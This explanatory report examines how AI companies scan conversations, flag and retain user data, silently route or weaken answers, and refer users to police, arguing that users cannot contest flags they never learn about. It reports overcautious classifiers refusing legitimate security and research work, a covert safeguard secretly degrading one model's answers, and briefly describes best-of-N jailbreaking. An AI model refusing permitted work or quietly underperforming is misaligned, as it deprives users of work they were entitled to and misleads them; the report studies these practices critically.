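# Contesting AI Companies' Misuse Monitoring When Users Are Never Told They Were Flagged

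## How AI companies scan conversations and flag users

When someone types a message into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, automated systems check the message and the reply for signs that the person is breaking OpenAI's rules or may hurt somebody. Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (maker of Gemini) and Microsoft (which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service) run similar checks. These checks are part of *abuse monitoring*, in which a provider scans prompts, outputs and account behaviour for breaches of its rules or signs of harm. The *provider* is the company that runs the model, whether people use it directly or through another firm's app.

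Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, though that total can include bans for reasons other than misuse, such as breaking the rules on which countries may use Claude.

A banned user soon finds out because the product stops working. But a user may see no sign that a company has kept a conversation for longer than usual, let an employee read it, applied a stricter filter to the account or, in a small number of cases, contacted the police.

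A *flag* is a record that marks a message, a conversation or a whole account as possibly dangerous or against the rules. A *false positive* is a flag that does not meet the company's own criterion. An *enforcement action* is a step the company takes against an account because of a flag, such as a warning, a restriction or a ban. A *silent measure* is a consequence of a flag that the company does not disclose to the user and the user cannot easily notice. *Contestability* is the practical ability to learn of a decision, dispute it with someone who has the power to change it, and get it corrected.

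Appeal procedures let users dispute and correct decisions they know about. The central difficulty is that users may never learn of a decision. On its general moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, last updated on 29 July 2026, OpenAI offers an appeals form to anyone who thinks an enforcement action was a mistake. It also writes that it "may" notify the person of the action and the reasons, so it can act without giving notice. OpenAI describes no way to appeal a flag that has not led to an enforcement action.

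Suppose a novelist spends a week asking ChatGPT how her villain would smuggle a weapon into a stadium. An automated system flags the conversation as possible attack planning. A reviewer reads it, sees that it is fiction and closes the case. The novelist never learns that a stranger read the conversation. She also wouldn't know if the reviewer had left the flag in place as a low priority, so she would have nothing to write on a form to contest it.

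People under secret state surveillance are in a similar position to users who are never told they were flagged, and surveillance law has developed ways of dealing with it. Whether any of these would work against a private company depends on exactly what the company does between receiving a message and banning the user, so this report describes that process first.

### From message to flag

In *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), a post about violence, OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and other systems it does not name to analyze what users write and how they behave.

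A classifier is an automated system that scores how likely content is to belong to a category such as violence or cyberattack. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, so a company can give it a written policy and a conversation and ask whether the conversation breaks the policy. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of a file, such as an image, and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, so it catches copies but misses anything new. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as terms or web addresses.

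The previous two tools give a yes or a no, whereas a classifier gives each message a score. The company sets a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more real misuse but also flags more innocent users, such as novelists.

Microsoft's classifiers sort harmful text and images in prompts and outputs into categories and assign a severity level to each, according to its description of abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure. Google also runs automated safety classifiers as the first step in monitoring its cloud customers, according to its documentation from November 2026.

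Some checks finish before the user sees any of the answer. Anthropic's safety filters, for example, can block a reply when a detection model marks the content as harmful. Other checks run later on stored text and can cover hundreds of messages at once. These later checks explain most of what providers keep and how long they keep it.

### Who reviews a flag, and what can follow

OpenAI said in April that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations by reviewing the exchange that triggered the flag, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. It explained that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance, which fairly describes the novelist's case.

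The reviewers may dismiss the flag, mark it as low risk, or escalate it for more detailed review. If they find a violation that OpenAI punishes with a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which can end in a report to the police.

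OpenAI adds that most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between the company and the user and make clear that the user has crossed a line. There is no reason to doubt this for bans, but it does not cover flags that reviewers dismiss. OpenAI does not say in either document whether a dismissed flag stays on the account's record.

It is also unclear how many flags people review. OpenAI's April post suggests that staff look at all of them, but in the July page the company writes only that its team "may review flagged content". The two texts may differ in scope, since the April post is mainly about violence, but the weaker wording is newer and covers all flagged content.

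Microsoft is more explicit about using AI to review flagged content. By default, a model reviews a sample of the flagged prompts and outputs. Employees step in when the model's confidence is too low in a complex case or when automated review is unavailable, and they can confirm or correct the classification. So when one model flags a customer's content, often only a second model reviews it.

Google's *Additional usage policies* for developers who build on Gemini provide for automated scanning of all usage and manual review of projects that consistently show suspicious activity. Authorised employees "may" assess flagged content. Google can then ask the developer about the use by email, limit or suspend access, or, as a last resort, close the account, which also ends access to other Google services.

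The May 2026 version of Anthropic's Usage Policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, allows the company to throttle, suspend or terminate access and to block or modify the model's outputs. Throttling and modified outputs are less obvious to a user than a suspension.

### What providers keep, and for how long

AI companies usually keep records of a conversation longer if it has been flagged. Anthropic's retention periods are the longest among these four companies' published figures. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation with Claude, it disappears from the chat history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. But if automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation of the Usage Policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to 2 years and the classification scores for up to 7, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's *How long do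 you store my organization's data?* gives the same two periods for business and API customers. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other firms' software send requests to a model.) Anthropic automatically deletes business users' "incognito" chats within 30 days unless its systems have flagged them.

An automated flag is enough to start the longer retention period. Anthropic does not require a human to confirm the violation, and it mentions no notice to the user. By the definition above, this is a silent measure, and probably a very common one. Because Anthropic keeps the text for 2 years and the score for 7, a score can remain for five years after the text it was based on is deleted. If a user learned of the score in year four and disputed it, Anthropic might have nothing left to check it against. Anthropic does not say in these documents what it does with scores that old.

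OpenAI's retention periods for its API are shorter. It keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer, with no upper limit, where the law requires it or where doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or any third party from harm. These rules cover developers who use the API but not people who use ChatGPT.

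Some business customers had agreements, known as zero data retention, under which providers stored none of their data. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models, which it calls covered models. From 9 June it kept all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The change affected organisations that previously had zero data retention, but not consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

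Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention on the grounds that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each attempt may look insignificant, and a system that discards every message after checking it won't detect the series. This is a good reason to store text for some weeks, but a much weaker reason to keep scores for seven years.

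Businesses objected anyway. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, hospitals and law firms could not let an outside company hold their clients' data, and that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. On 1 September Anthropic partly gave way. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the stored text can be kept in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated tools analyse it there.

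As of late November 2026, the 30-day retention minimum is still the default for covered models, which now include models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible business customers can have zero retention for the Fable models in their own internal applications for a limited time, until the new system reaches them. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, which covers only the storage and review of stored text. Real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so customers with zero retention can still be flagged.

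| Service | What the provider stores for monitoring | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer and business accounts | Text that automated systems have flagged | Up to 2 years |
| The same accounts | Classification scores for flagged text | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, covered models | All prompts and outputs, by default | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI, API | Logs with prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
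| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | Prompts from activity that looks suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Prompts and outputs for human review | No published period |

Large customers can negotiate exemptions from much of this monitoring. Google exempts companies with a master agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models by default. Microsoft will switch off storage and human review for approved customers, but only those that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme can apply. OpenAI also requires prior approval, and even for approved customers it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

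Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the flags. A customer that uses the exemption to keep strangers from reading its prompts may therefore be more likely to have them misjudged by the automated system.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its answer to the same problem. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that customers can use the information in their own systems to investigate alerts and enforcement decisions, and can choose to share some of it if they appeal. Anthropic's new system likewise sends flags straight to the customer, whose own staff then handle them.

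Contestable monitoring is therefore technically possible. A bank that signs up for either system learns of the flag, can see the text and knows whom to contact. A person with an ordinary subscription has no such arrangement, and neither does the bank employee who typed the prompt, because the alert goes to the employer.

### Flags on accounts

The flags described so far mostly apply to pieces of text. Providers also judge accounts, so one request can be treated more harshly because of another from the same account.

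According to OpenAI, a message can look harmless on its own while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. Microsoft has published more detail about how its system works. It scores each customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of the harmful content that classifiers find. It also depends on whether the behaviour seems intentional, with repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards counting as evidence, and on how the behaviour is changing over time.

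Tracking how often a user asks about forbidden subjects makes sense against attackers, but it also counts against people whose legitimate work lies close to those subjects. Someone who tests the security of computer networks for a living may ask forty questions a week about breaking into them. Each question may be harmless on its own, but together they can resemble a criminal's record, and the tester will find it hard to guess which question led to the flag, if any one of them did.

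An account-level flag can then change how the company treats later, unrelated requests. Anthropic has described "enhanced safety filters", which make its detection models more sensitive and which it may apply temporarily to users who repeatedly violate its policies. In the notation above, Anthropic lowers *t* for that account. Suppose the usual threshold is 0.8 and the stricter one is 0.5 (both numbers are invented), and a question about safe doses of a painkiller scores 0.6. Most users would get an answer, but the novelist, who is asking about her father's prescription, would get a refusal because her account has collected a few flags for stadium plots. She may well conclude that Claude doesn't answer that sort of question for anyone.

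OpenAI also considers past and repeat violations when it decides on an enforcement action. If it counts an early false positive as a past violation, a user who never heard about that flag could later be banned for something that would otherwise have led to a warning.

Appeals are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring because a user may regain an account while the flags and risk score remain. OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action if an appeal succeeds, but it makes no promise about the flags that led to the action or about a risk score based partly on other conversations.

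### When the user is another company's customer

Many people use AI models without opening an account with the company that made them. A language-learning app or a customer service chatbot may send every message to OpenAI or Anthropic in the background. The firm that runs the app, called the *operator*, has the contract with the AI provider, and the person using the app, the *end user*, deals only with the operator.

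The provider still needs to tell end users apart, because otherwise it can only act against the whole app. OpenAI does this with a safety identifier, a string of characters that the operator attaches to each request to represent one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommend that operators create it by hashing a username or email address, which means running that text through a function that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. For visitors who have not logged in, the operator can send a session ID. OpenAI can then see that the same person sent a hundred requests without receiving a name. Identifiers are optional, but operators have a strong incentive to use them. Anthropic also asks operators for hashed IDs, and suggests that operators themselves warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders.

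OpenAI's safety checks, introduced with GPT-5, sort requests by risk. According to its documentation, if an organisation's requests don't include an identifier for each user and repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, the organisation gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model, so one customer's misuse can cut off access for all of an app's users.

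When a request includes an identifier for the user, OpenAI's measures apply to that individual. OpenAI may first delay the reply while it runs extra checks, and it advises operators to add a loading spinner to make the wait less unpleasant. If it has high confidence that the person violated its policies, it blocks the identifier from its models, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. According to its current documentation, these measures mainly target people with suspicious biology or chemistry activity.

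OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier." For an end user, this rules out correction, the last of the three elements of contestability, even if the first two are met. Suppose a biology student discovers the block and persuades the operator to take up the case, and the operator persuades OpenAI. By OpenAI's description, nobody can lift the block on that identifier. The operator could presumably assign the student a new one, but OpenAI also tells operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, so a conscientious operator would hesitate.

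The student is unlikely to get even that far. OpenAI lets operators route warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier into their own investigation or support process. The operator, which holds the contract, receives the notice and decides whether to tell the student that OpenAI blocked the account or just that "something went wrong". OpenAI can't send its reasons to the student directly because it doesn't have the student's name, and the operator can share only as much of the reasoning as OpenAI passed on.

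Microsoft's procedure is similar. It emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse above a threshold and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. This is decent treatment of the customer, but Microsoft uses that term for the business that rents the model. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a tool that gives these businesses "insights on potentially abusive end-users", but it does not mention the end users receiving anything.

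Even customers with a contract can struggle to find out what happened. In May 2026, a startup using Azure posted on a public forum, Microsoft Q&A (2026), that it had seen a message about suspicious activity and then couldn't set up any model for days. A moderator replied that abuse detection had temporarily blocked the startup's resource. An end user of the startup's product would not have known to post there, because nobody had told them that Azure was involved.

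### Do providers share flags with one another?

App developers often get access to a model through a cloud service that resells it. Whether the model's maker learns about a flag then varies by reseller.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own systems and does its own monitoring. According to its data privacy terms, neither OpenAI nor the other makers of models it sells this way have access to prompts or outputs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a service called Bedrock. According to the October 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which AWS publishes for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review the flagged Claude traffic, and AWS does not share the stored text with the models' makers. Customers who qualify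 for Anthropic's new system have zero retention until 31 December 2026.

In April 2026, the general edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still stated that AWS might compile "anonymized classifier metrics" and share them with the model makers. The European edition from October lacks that sentence. AWS may have dropped the practice, or the difference may be only between the editions. Anthropic could learn from anonymised metrics that misuse is rising on Bedrock, but not who is responsible.

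Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must allow Google to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google says that both it and the models' makers run automated investigative tools on logged data for this class of model. According to Anthropic's June document, retained data from Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. Perhaps Anthropic's tools examine the data there, which would make both statements true, but neither company says so.

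The same question to the same Claude model can leave a flag with Amazon alone or with both Google and Anthropic, depending on which cloud provider the app's operator uses. The app's user usually has no way to know which companies would hold a flag, and so does not know whose records to request.

Several rival AI companies can hold the same identifier for the same person. The web hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that lets an app switch between models from different makers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway forwards an end user's identifier to whichever provider serves the request, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and sends the same identifier to the next provider if the first one fails. A shared identifier would make it easy for these companies to exchange information about a user. Vercel describes only the forwarding of identifiers, and the model makers'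 monitoring terms leave open whether rival labs tell one another about individual users they have flagged.

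## What happens after a flag, and what the user can see

A user can lose their account over a flag, or the flag can sit in a database and change nothing. Providers have several options in between, which the table below orders by how easily the user can notice them, not by severity. A warning email is annoying but obvious, while an answer the company has deliberately weakened looks like any other and may end up in somebody's work.

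| Consequence | What the user sees | Reason the user gets | Where an objection can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The account stops working | Sometimes details, sometimes only a broad ground | Appeal form, email or support |
| Warning | An email or a notice | A category, such as "cyber abuse" | Email or support |
| Extra safety check | A delay with a message, or a block | A general statement about safety | Feedback button, or support after repeated blocks |
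| Announced switch to a weaker model | A notice of which model answered | Usually the topic area | Feedback tools, where the product has them |
| Unannounced switch to a weaker model | Perhaps a change in speed or style | None | The same tools, if the user finds out |
| Hidden weakening of answers | A normal-looking answer | None | Nowhere in practice |
| Stored flag with no other effect | Nothing | None | Nowhere in practice |

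### Bans, warnings and extra checks

A banned Claude user can still log in, and must do so to open the appeal form. Anthropic writes on its appeals page that its Safeguards team can then look into why it disabled the account. The user can also delete the account or export its data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and click a button to request a review.

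Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its Usage Policy, and anyone who disagrees can email the company. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much violating content comes from the whole account. A developer may therefore get a warning that isn't tied to any particular prompt, which makes it harder to contest.

A warning can be hard to dispute even when only one person typed the prompts. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, horiyuko157 described getting the email after ordinary web-page work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asked whether a manual review could remove the warning, and complained that an AI agent had already answered the request with a "No". A reply suggested that a page editor the user had built might have resembled misuse. One forum post can't show how common this is, but it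 illustrates how little users can say in their own defence when the email names a category of misuse without identifying the flagged content.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a milder measure for GPT-5.6, then its new model. When automated systems suspect a cybersecurity or biology risk, another automated check runs before the answer appears. The user sees a message that "this request requires additional safety checks" and waits. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says such a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation.

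The content of a request can trigger the check, but so can a high volume of recent requests that the systems classify as risky. In the second case, the check can run on every request from the account. A network security tester might then ask for help with a wedding speech and have to wait for a safety check. Since the message refers to "this request", the tester would reasonably suspect that the speech had triggered the check. Some versions of OpenAI's apps still showed an older, more informative message: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

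These account-wide checks are temporary but have no fixed length, because new risky activity extends them. Pressing the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't immediately lift the checks. A user whose clearly harmless requests keep getting blocked can write to OpenAI's support team. Professionals can also apply for Trusted Access, a programme that relaxes some restrictions for people OpenAI has vetted.

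The forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* describes a block from the user's side. In August, a researcher with a deadline was counting on Codex to work through the night, but it stopped with a notice about the security risks of biological research. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. The researcher at least knew that a safety filter had stopped the work, and could plan around it or apply for Trusted Access.

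OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes harsher measures for developers who use its API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access to the model for seven days, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Developers can contact support to ask for access sooner. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings before it cuts off a single end user, but not before it cuts off a whole organisation that sends no user identifiers.

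### Announced switches to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted partners, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for general use. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic promised in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that "users will be informed whenever this occurs".

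Anthropic put the share of sessions with any such switch at under 5% on average, but some kinds of work trigger the classifiers far more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Fable hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic ran those trials itself, so no real attacker was involved. Many of the refusals may still not count as false positives, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch whole topics.

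Anthropic's own apps show users which model answered. Software that calls the API gets a refusal and its category by default, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response data records the switch. The person using a developer's app then sees a notice only if the developer builds one, so they may not know that the model changed.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex switch

OpenAI had used the same kind of switch four months earlier, before it had finished building the notices. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk rules. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) told developers and security professionals that the company's new monitoring might affect them while it adjusted the classifiers, but it didn't explain how.

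According to *Cyber Safety*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities. Only the latest alpha (early test) version of Codex's command-line program showed users a message when this happened. OpenAI expected to add the message to its other Codex programs "in the next few days".

Some users found out by themselves. On 12 February a paying subscriber posted *Ask HN* (2026) on the technology forum Hacker News, asking whether OpenAI was silently sending requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. Codex had worked normally that morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found a response from 20:41 UTC that listed its model as GPT-5.2. The record was accurate, so anyone who thought to look could learn which model had answered. But few people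 read trace logs when a program gets slow, and the log entry in the post gave no reason for the switch.

Users could report a mistaken switch to OpenAI with a feedback command, or regain the stronger model by joining Trusted Access, which individuals could do by verifying their identity. Verification may be quicker, but it doesn't settle whether the flag was right. It may also have been unreliable, since a commenter in the *Ask HN* thread later reported that the switching had returned even though they had verified.

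According to its documentation, OpenAI mostly checked whole accounts at this stage and planned to move to checking individual requests. A flagged developer could therefore lose access to the stronger model even for harmless work.

OpenAI had published the practice, so "concealment" would be too strong a word. Another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company's plan to add notices to every version of Codex, with a link to the verification process. But OpenAI put the restriction into effect before the notices, so for users affected in between, it had the same effect as a secret policy unless they had read the documentation.

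By June, under OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, users who didn't want to wait for a safety check could choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI wrote that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". This is an improvement on February, but the commitment is narrow, because it covers only a button the user presses and doesn't rule out a silent switch by some other mechanism.

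OpenAI then removed the sentence. The shorter version from late July, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, contains no promise about silent switching and omits the explanation that checks can apply to a whole account. OpenAI may only have wanted a simpler help page, and the edit isn't evidence that it resumed silent switching. But a user who relied on the June text can't tell whether it still holds.

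### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

For a few days in June, Anthropic had a safeguard designed to leave no traces, whereas a switch between models leaves some, such as a different speed or a name in a log.

Fable's launch post listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas its classifiers covered. Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card added a fourth area, the development of frontier language models, which included designing specialised chips and building the systems that prepare data for a model's initial training. Anthropic wrote that, unlike its measures in the other areas, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the section's original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

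Fable would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights that change the model's behaviour, and leaves the original weights unchanged. None of these methods needs a second model, so a user who checked the logs for a different model name would not have found one.

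Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected the model to become less effective at the restricted work but otherwise to behave much the same. Whether the side effects stay that small depends heavily on tuning. Anthropic reports in the revised system card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. An engineer who saw one of these failures would probably have concluded that the model was bad at the problem.

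Press coverage got some of this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers found Fable quietly rerouting certain requests to a lesser model, but Anthropic had written that this safeguard would not switch models. The safeguard against distillation did switch models, but Anthropic announced it in the launch post and told users each time. The critics learned of the hidden safeguard from the system card, not by detecting it in Fable's behavior.

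Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

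Howard's complaint is about who may use the model, so notifying users wouldn't resolve it. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to run the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they were frustrating, and described the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

Anthropic backed down within two days. In statements reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses. It also said that it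 had wanted to launch quickly, and that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and produce very few false positives.

On 11 June the company rewrote Section 1.5 to match. It explained there that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch sooner, and would improve their precision later. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. So more people would lose the stronger model by mistake, but they would know they had lost it.

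The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought that was a good trade. He argued that a hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests, but that people worry about in 3% of theirs, does more harm than an open downgrade in 0.3%. His numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning seems right. Users who know only that some answers are secretly weakened have reason to doubt every disappointing answer about machine learning, including those Anthropic never altered. With a notice, they lose some quality on one answer and can take that question elsewhere.

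Mowshowitz also pointed out, correctly, that every AI company restrains its models in ways users can't see, mostly through training. This makes the line less clear than some critics suggested. But training gives everyone the same model, while Anthropic's safeguard gave certain requests a worse one based on a classifier's judgment of each request, a judgment the user could show to be mistaken.

### What the companies promise, and what they leave out

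OpenAI's general terms, in the May 2026 version of its page *Transparency & content moderation*, list not only bans but also warnings, account restrictions, limits on sharing, and the removal of forum posts and of custom versions of ChatGPT from its store. Notice and review are both optional. OpenAI writes only that it "may" reassess a decision when the user appeals.

OpenAI introduces its list with "such as", so other measures could count. A switch to a weaker model might count as "limiting access", in which case the user could appeal it. An extra safety check fits the list less well, and a stored flag hardly fits it at all. OpenAI doesn't say on that page whether any of these measures count.

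Anthropic's appeals page covers bans, paused organisations and warnings. It has no procedure for users whose accounts Anthropic has put under stricter filters, or who want to challenge a classification score, which the company can keep for years. The novelist who asked about painkillers would have nothing to enter on a form for banned users.

Nearly all of these routes start from a notice. Anthropic's appeal form is for users whose accounts have been banned, and its email route is for users who have received a warning. For repeated blocks, OpenAI's support team asks for the exact safety message, the time, the model and, if available, the request ID. This is a sensible way to find the right record, but users who were never told about a measure applied to them have no message to provide.

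A user can write to support and ask whether the company has flagged them, but neither company promises on these pages to answer. Without an answer, the user has to guess. In *Three possible bugs*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber suspected that requests were going to a different model from the one selected. The subscriber couldn't determine which model was answering, and asked whether this was expected behaviour, a problem with the account or a bug. A safety measure, a fault or a busy server could each cause such a change, and each would call for a different complaint.

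### The reports that never arrive

Not telling users about flags also deprives the company of information about its own mistakes. The number of complaints about wrong flags is roughly the number of wrong flags, times the share that users notice, times the share of those users who complain. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 requests, and one in fifty users who notice will report it. The company receives about 20 reports if it notifies everyone. It would receive none if it notified nobody, even if the classifier had wrongly flagged a million requests, so a lack of complaints about a hidden measure is not evidence that it is accurate.

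Fable's launch was close to a natural experiment, because it included both visible and hidden safeguards. Users could see when the cybersecurity and biology filters acted, and examples spread online within a day or so. In many of them, the filters seemed oversensitive. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The hidden safeguard caused outrage, but no comparable set of examples emerged. Mowshowitz noted many confident claims on Twitter that it must affect far more than 0.03% of traffic. The critics couldn't support those claims with cases, because no user could tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

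A company can also find errors by having staff or a second model review a sample of flagged conversations, or by testing the classifier on requests it knows to be harmless. Anthropic presumably did some of this before it predicted "very few false positives". For obvious mistakes, such as a recipe flagged as chemistry, internal review may work better than waiting for complaints, since most people never complain.

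It works less well when the text alone doesn't show what the user intends. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Access, it gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. The programmer may be able to prove that the code is theirs, but only if someone asks or they learn of the flag. Much of the dispute over cybersecurity and biology flags is about requests like this one, so the missing reports would have been especially useful there.

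Hidden measures can also lead users to send misleading reports to support. Flagged users who notice an unexplained change may report it as slowness or a bug, as the Codex subscriber might have done without the logs, and their complaints may go to engineers who know nothing about the classifier. Users who were never flagged may blame a secret safeguard for an ordinary bad answer. The company then has to separate these reports from the real cases, and users can't help because they don't know whether they were flagged.

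A stored flag changes nothing about the product, so the user doesn't make even a confused complaint. By the time a ban gives the user something to appeal, the flag may be months old and the user may have forgotten the conversation that triggered it.

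## When the company reports a user to the authorities

A flag can also lead to a *referral*, in which the provider reports a user to the police or another authority that did not ask for the report. OpenAI makes referrals at the end of the deeper investigation that can follow human review. In that investigation, staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria" that the company has not published. Few flags get that far, but OpenAI can't undo a referral the way it can restore a banned account, because the authority has already read the report.

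### Who suspects the user first

When the police get a warrant for someone's messages, they already suspect that person, and a judge has reviewed their reasons. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that a company's referral reverses this order. The company searches conversations by its own criteria, finds one that its staff consider dangerous, and gives the police a suspect they did not have.

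When the police request user data, the company acts as a check on them. OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). Between July and December 2025, it received 75 requests for content and disclosed data for 62. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data for one. Some of the other nine may have concerned people without an account, but OpenAI could still review what the police wanted and refuse. When OpenAI itself refers a user to the police, nobody outside the company acts as a check, because OpenAI writes the criterion, runs the classifiers, reads the conversation and decides whether there is an emergency.

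US law mostly lets the company decide whether to report a user. The Stored Communications Act, which protects email and other messages held by a provider, generally requires police to get a warrant to read them. But a provider may choose to disclose messages related to an emergency if it believes in good faith that somebody faces death or serious physical injury and that disclosure can't wait. The Act has other exceptions, including one for protecting the provider's own rights or property. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots.

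A different statute covers child sexual abuse material, and it does require reporting. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, whether or not a child is in immediate danger. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user and the victim as well as the material itself. It also says it may file several reports about one user or one image, so the number of reports doesn't show how many people it has reported.

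OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for the first half of 2026. The table shows them next to the company's figure for referrals, which covers the following three months.

| Route to the authorities | What starts it | Must OpenAI disclose? | OpenAI's latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal demand | An agency with legal process | Yes, if the demand is valid | 766 in six months, 146 of them for content |
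| Emergency request | An agency that cites a danger to life | No | 28 in six months |
| Referral | OpenAI's own monitoring | No | Over 200 in three months |
| Child-abuse report | OpenAI's knowledge of apparent abuse material | Yes | 126,597 in six months |

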